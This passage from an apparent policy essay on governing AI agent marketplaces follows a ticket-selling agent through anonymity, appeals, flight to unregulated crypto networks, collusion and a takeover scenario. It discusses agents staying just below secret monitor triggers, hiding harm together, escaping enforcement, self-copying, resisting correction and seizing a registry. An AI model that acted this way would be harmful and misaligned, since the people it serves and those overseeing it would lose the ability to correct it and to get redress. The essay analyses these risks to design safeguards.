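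Travel agents would face less legal risk if each decided separately how to respond to the ombudsman's public findings, and even less if a law required them to refuse sellers on the list. Members of a scheme should also avoid sharing prices and sales figures with each other, because neither helps to protect the elderly woman.

### The people behind the agents

If every agent carried a permanent ID, the companies it dealt with could combine their records. The traveller's agent might search for flights, order medicine and apply for jobs under the same ID. Flanagan worries that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let services link one person's activities.

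Flanagan also points out that an agent can prove it is authorised to do something without revealing who authorised it. The traveller's agent could show that someone had authorised up to £200 for a ticket, and use a different ID with each shop. The airline would still need the passenger's name, but a price-comparison site would not.

Sellers have a weaker claim to anonymity. The ticket agency takes money from the public, and the elderly woman needs to know whom to sue. A scheme could therefore require public registration for agents that sell and leave most buyers' agents anonymous. Hard cases would remain, such as someone who sells a banned book or rents out a room in their own home. An intermediary could keep such a seller's name sealed, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but this would protect the bookseller only if the intermediary could resist a government that wanted the name.

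### Appeals

Suppose the ombudsman upholds a false complaint from C, and every marketplace suspends B for 30 days. At £800 a day, the ticket agency loses £24,000, and some of its customers may never return. The agency would need a right to dispute the mistake, as a borrower can with a credit file, but with a quicker answer.

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives businesses and individuals part of this when a large online platform suspends them. They can complain to the platform, which must not leave the decision entirely to software, and they can take the dispute to an independent body. An agent scheme could add a milder penalty while an appeal is pending. If B could sell only refundable tickets until someone decided its appeal, it would keep most of its income and could not repeat what it did to the elderly woman.

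However, appeals conflict with one way of catching cheats. Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to keep their exact triggers secret so that agents can't stay just below them, but the ticket agency would struggle to contest a suspension under a rule it had never seen. Publishing the rule but hiding which conversations an auditor will check would mostly solve this problem.

### Leaving for another network

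An agent can avoid the rules by trading where nobody enforces them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), anyone can open an account on many blockchains and send money without registering or identifying themselves. Payments there are also irreversible, so a cheated customer can't get a refund through the payment system.

Whether the ticket agency would move B there depends on how much business it could take along. Let *V* be what B earns under the rules, *g* the extra it could earn by breaking them, and *s* the share of its business available on the other network. Leaving pays when

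*s* × (*V* + *g*) > *V*.

Suppose B earns £800 a day honestly and could earn another £200 from five pressured sales at £40 each. B would gain by leaving the main network only if it kept more than 80% of its business. That is unlikely, because the airline and most passengers would still be on the main network. Fraud would also be more common among the sellers and buyers who left to escape the rules.

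A more demanding norm makes leaving more attractive. If the main network also banned personalised prices, and this cost B another £300 a day, B would need to keep only half its business for leaving to be worthwhile. The sellers with the most to gain from cheating would probably leave first. If enough customers followed them, *s* would rise for the remaining sellers and some of them would leave too. This is another reason to keep the compulsory minimum narrow.

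The ticket agency could also use both networks, selling tickets honestly on the main one while using a second agent to sell customers' medical details on an open one. It would lose nothing on the main network unless someone linked it to the second agent. Investigators' best chance might come when the agency tried to exchange its cryptocurrency for pounds or dollars. Allen and colleagues note that American guidance from 2013 treats exchange businesses, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters, which have to check who their customers are.

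An agent that spent its cryptocurrency directly on computing power would not need an exchange. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency could produce autonomous agents that nobody can stop, but they consider it an open question which threats of this kind are realistic. Cloud companies might not be able to stop such agents either. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 Anthropic report that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

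The main network could discourage agents from leaving by excluding anyone who trades with agents outside it. It would then have to trace its members' payments, which would considerably reduce their privacy. A country might also accept agents that others had banned, so Tomašev and colleagues call for basic safety standards that apply to agent markets everywhere.

### Hiding harm together

Agents can also stay on the main network and help each other hide what they do. If B and C both invent seat shortages, each could report the other, but both might earn more by keeping quiet, and they would not need to discuss it. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. Sellers' agents might similarly learn that if they report another agent, it will report them.

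Competition authorities often break up cartels by giving immunity to the first member to confess. A marketplace could offer C a lighter penalty for reporting shortages that both sellers had invented, provided C also refunded its own victims. Random audits would help too, because they don't depend on a confession.

The ticket agency might instead corrupt the buyer's side. It could pay A's owner £6 for every booking, and A might then overlook complaints. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching payment records for suspicious patterns, such as money that moves in circles. But the agency could instead buy the company that runs A. Sine, the GoDaddy executive, describes a similar case in which a supplier buys a purchasing agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. He says ANS would let businesses check whether an agent's ownership had changed, though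 the traveller would still have to find out what the new owner had told A to do.

### If agents control what others need

So far, B has had a strong reason to stay on the main network, because people and their companies own most of what it needs: customers' money, airline seats and computing power. If agents came to control most of these things, B could move to a network run by agents and keep nearly all its business. With *s* close to one, even a small gain from breaking a norm that protects humans would make leaving worthwhile.

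Agents could then threaten to exclude people. People might need access to the agents' network to buy a ticket or rent a computer, and the agents would set the conditions. The agents could still choose to protect people, but a boycott by humans would do them little harm if they didn't. In that case, Hendrycks's doubt about how long reciprocity would protect people would fully apply.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group of agents could gain enough power to resist correction. It might even take over the registry and use it to exclude others. The researchers recommend limiting how much power and computing capacity any agent, owner or group can accumulate within a market. These limits would not be enough if thousands of separate agents together owned most of the economy. People would also need to keep enough of these resources themselves, or at least ensure that agents' holdings belong to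 legal owners whom a court could still order to pay the elderly woman her £310.
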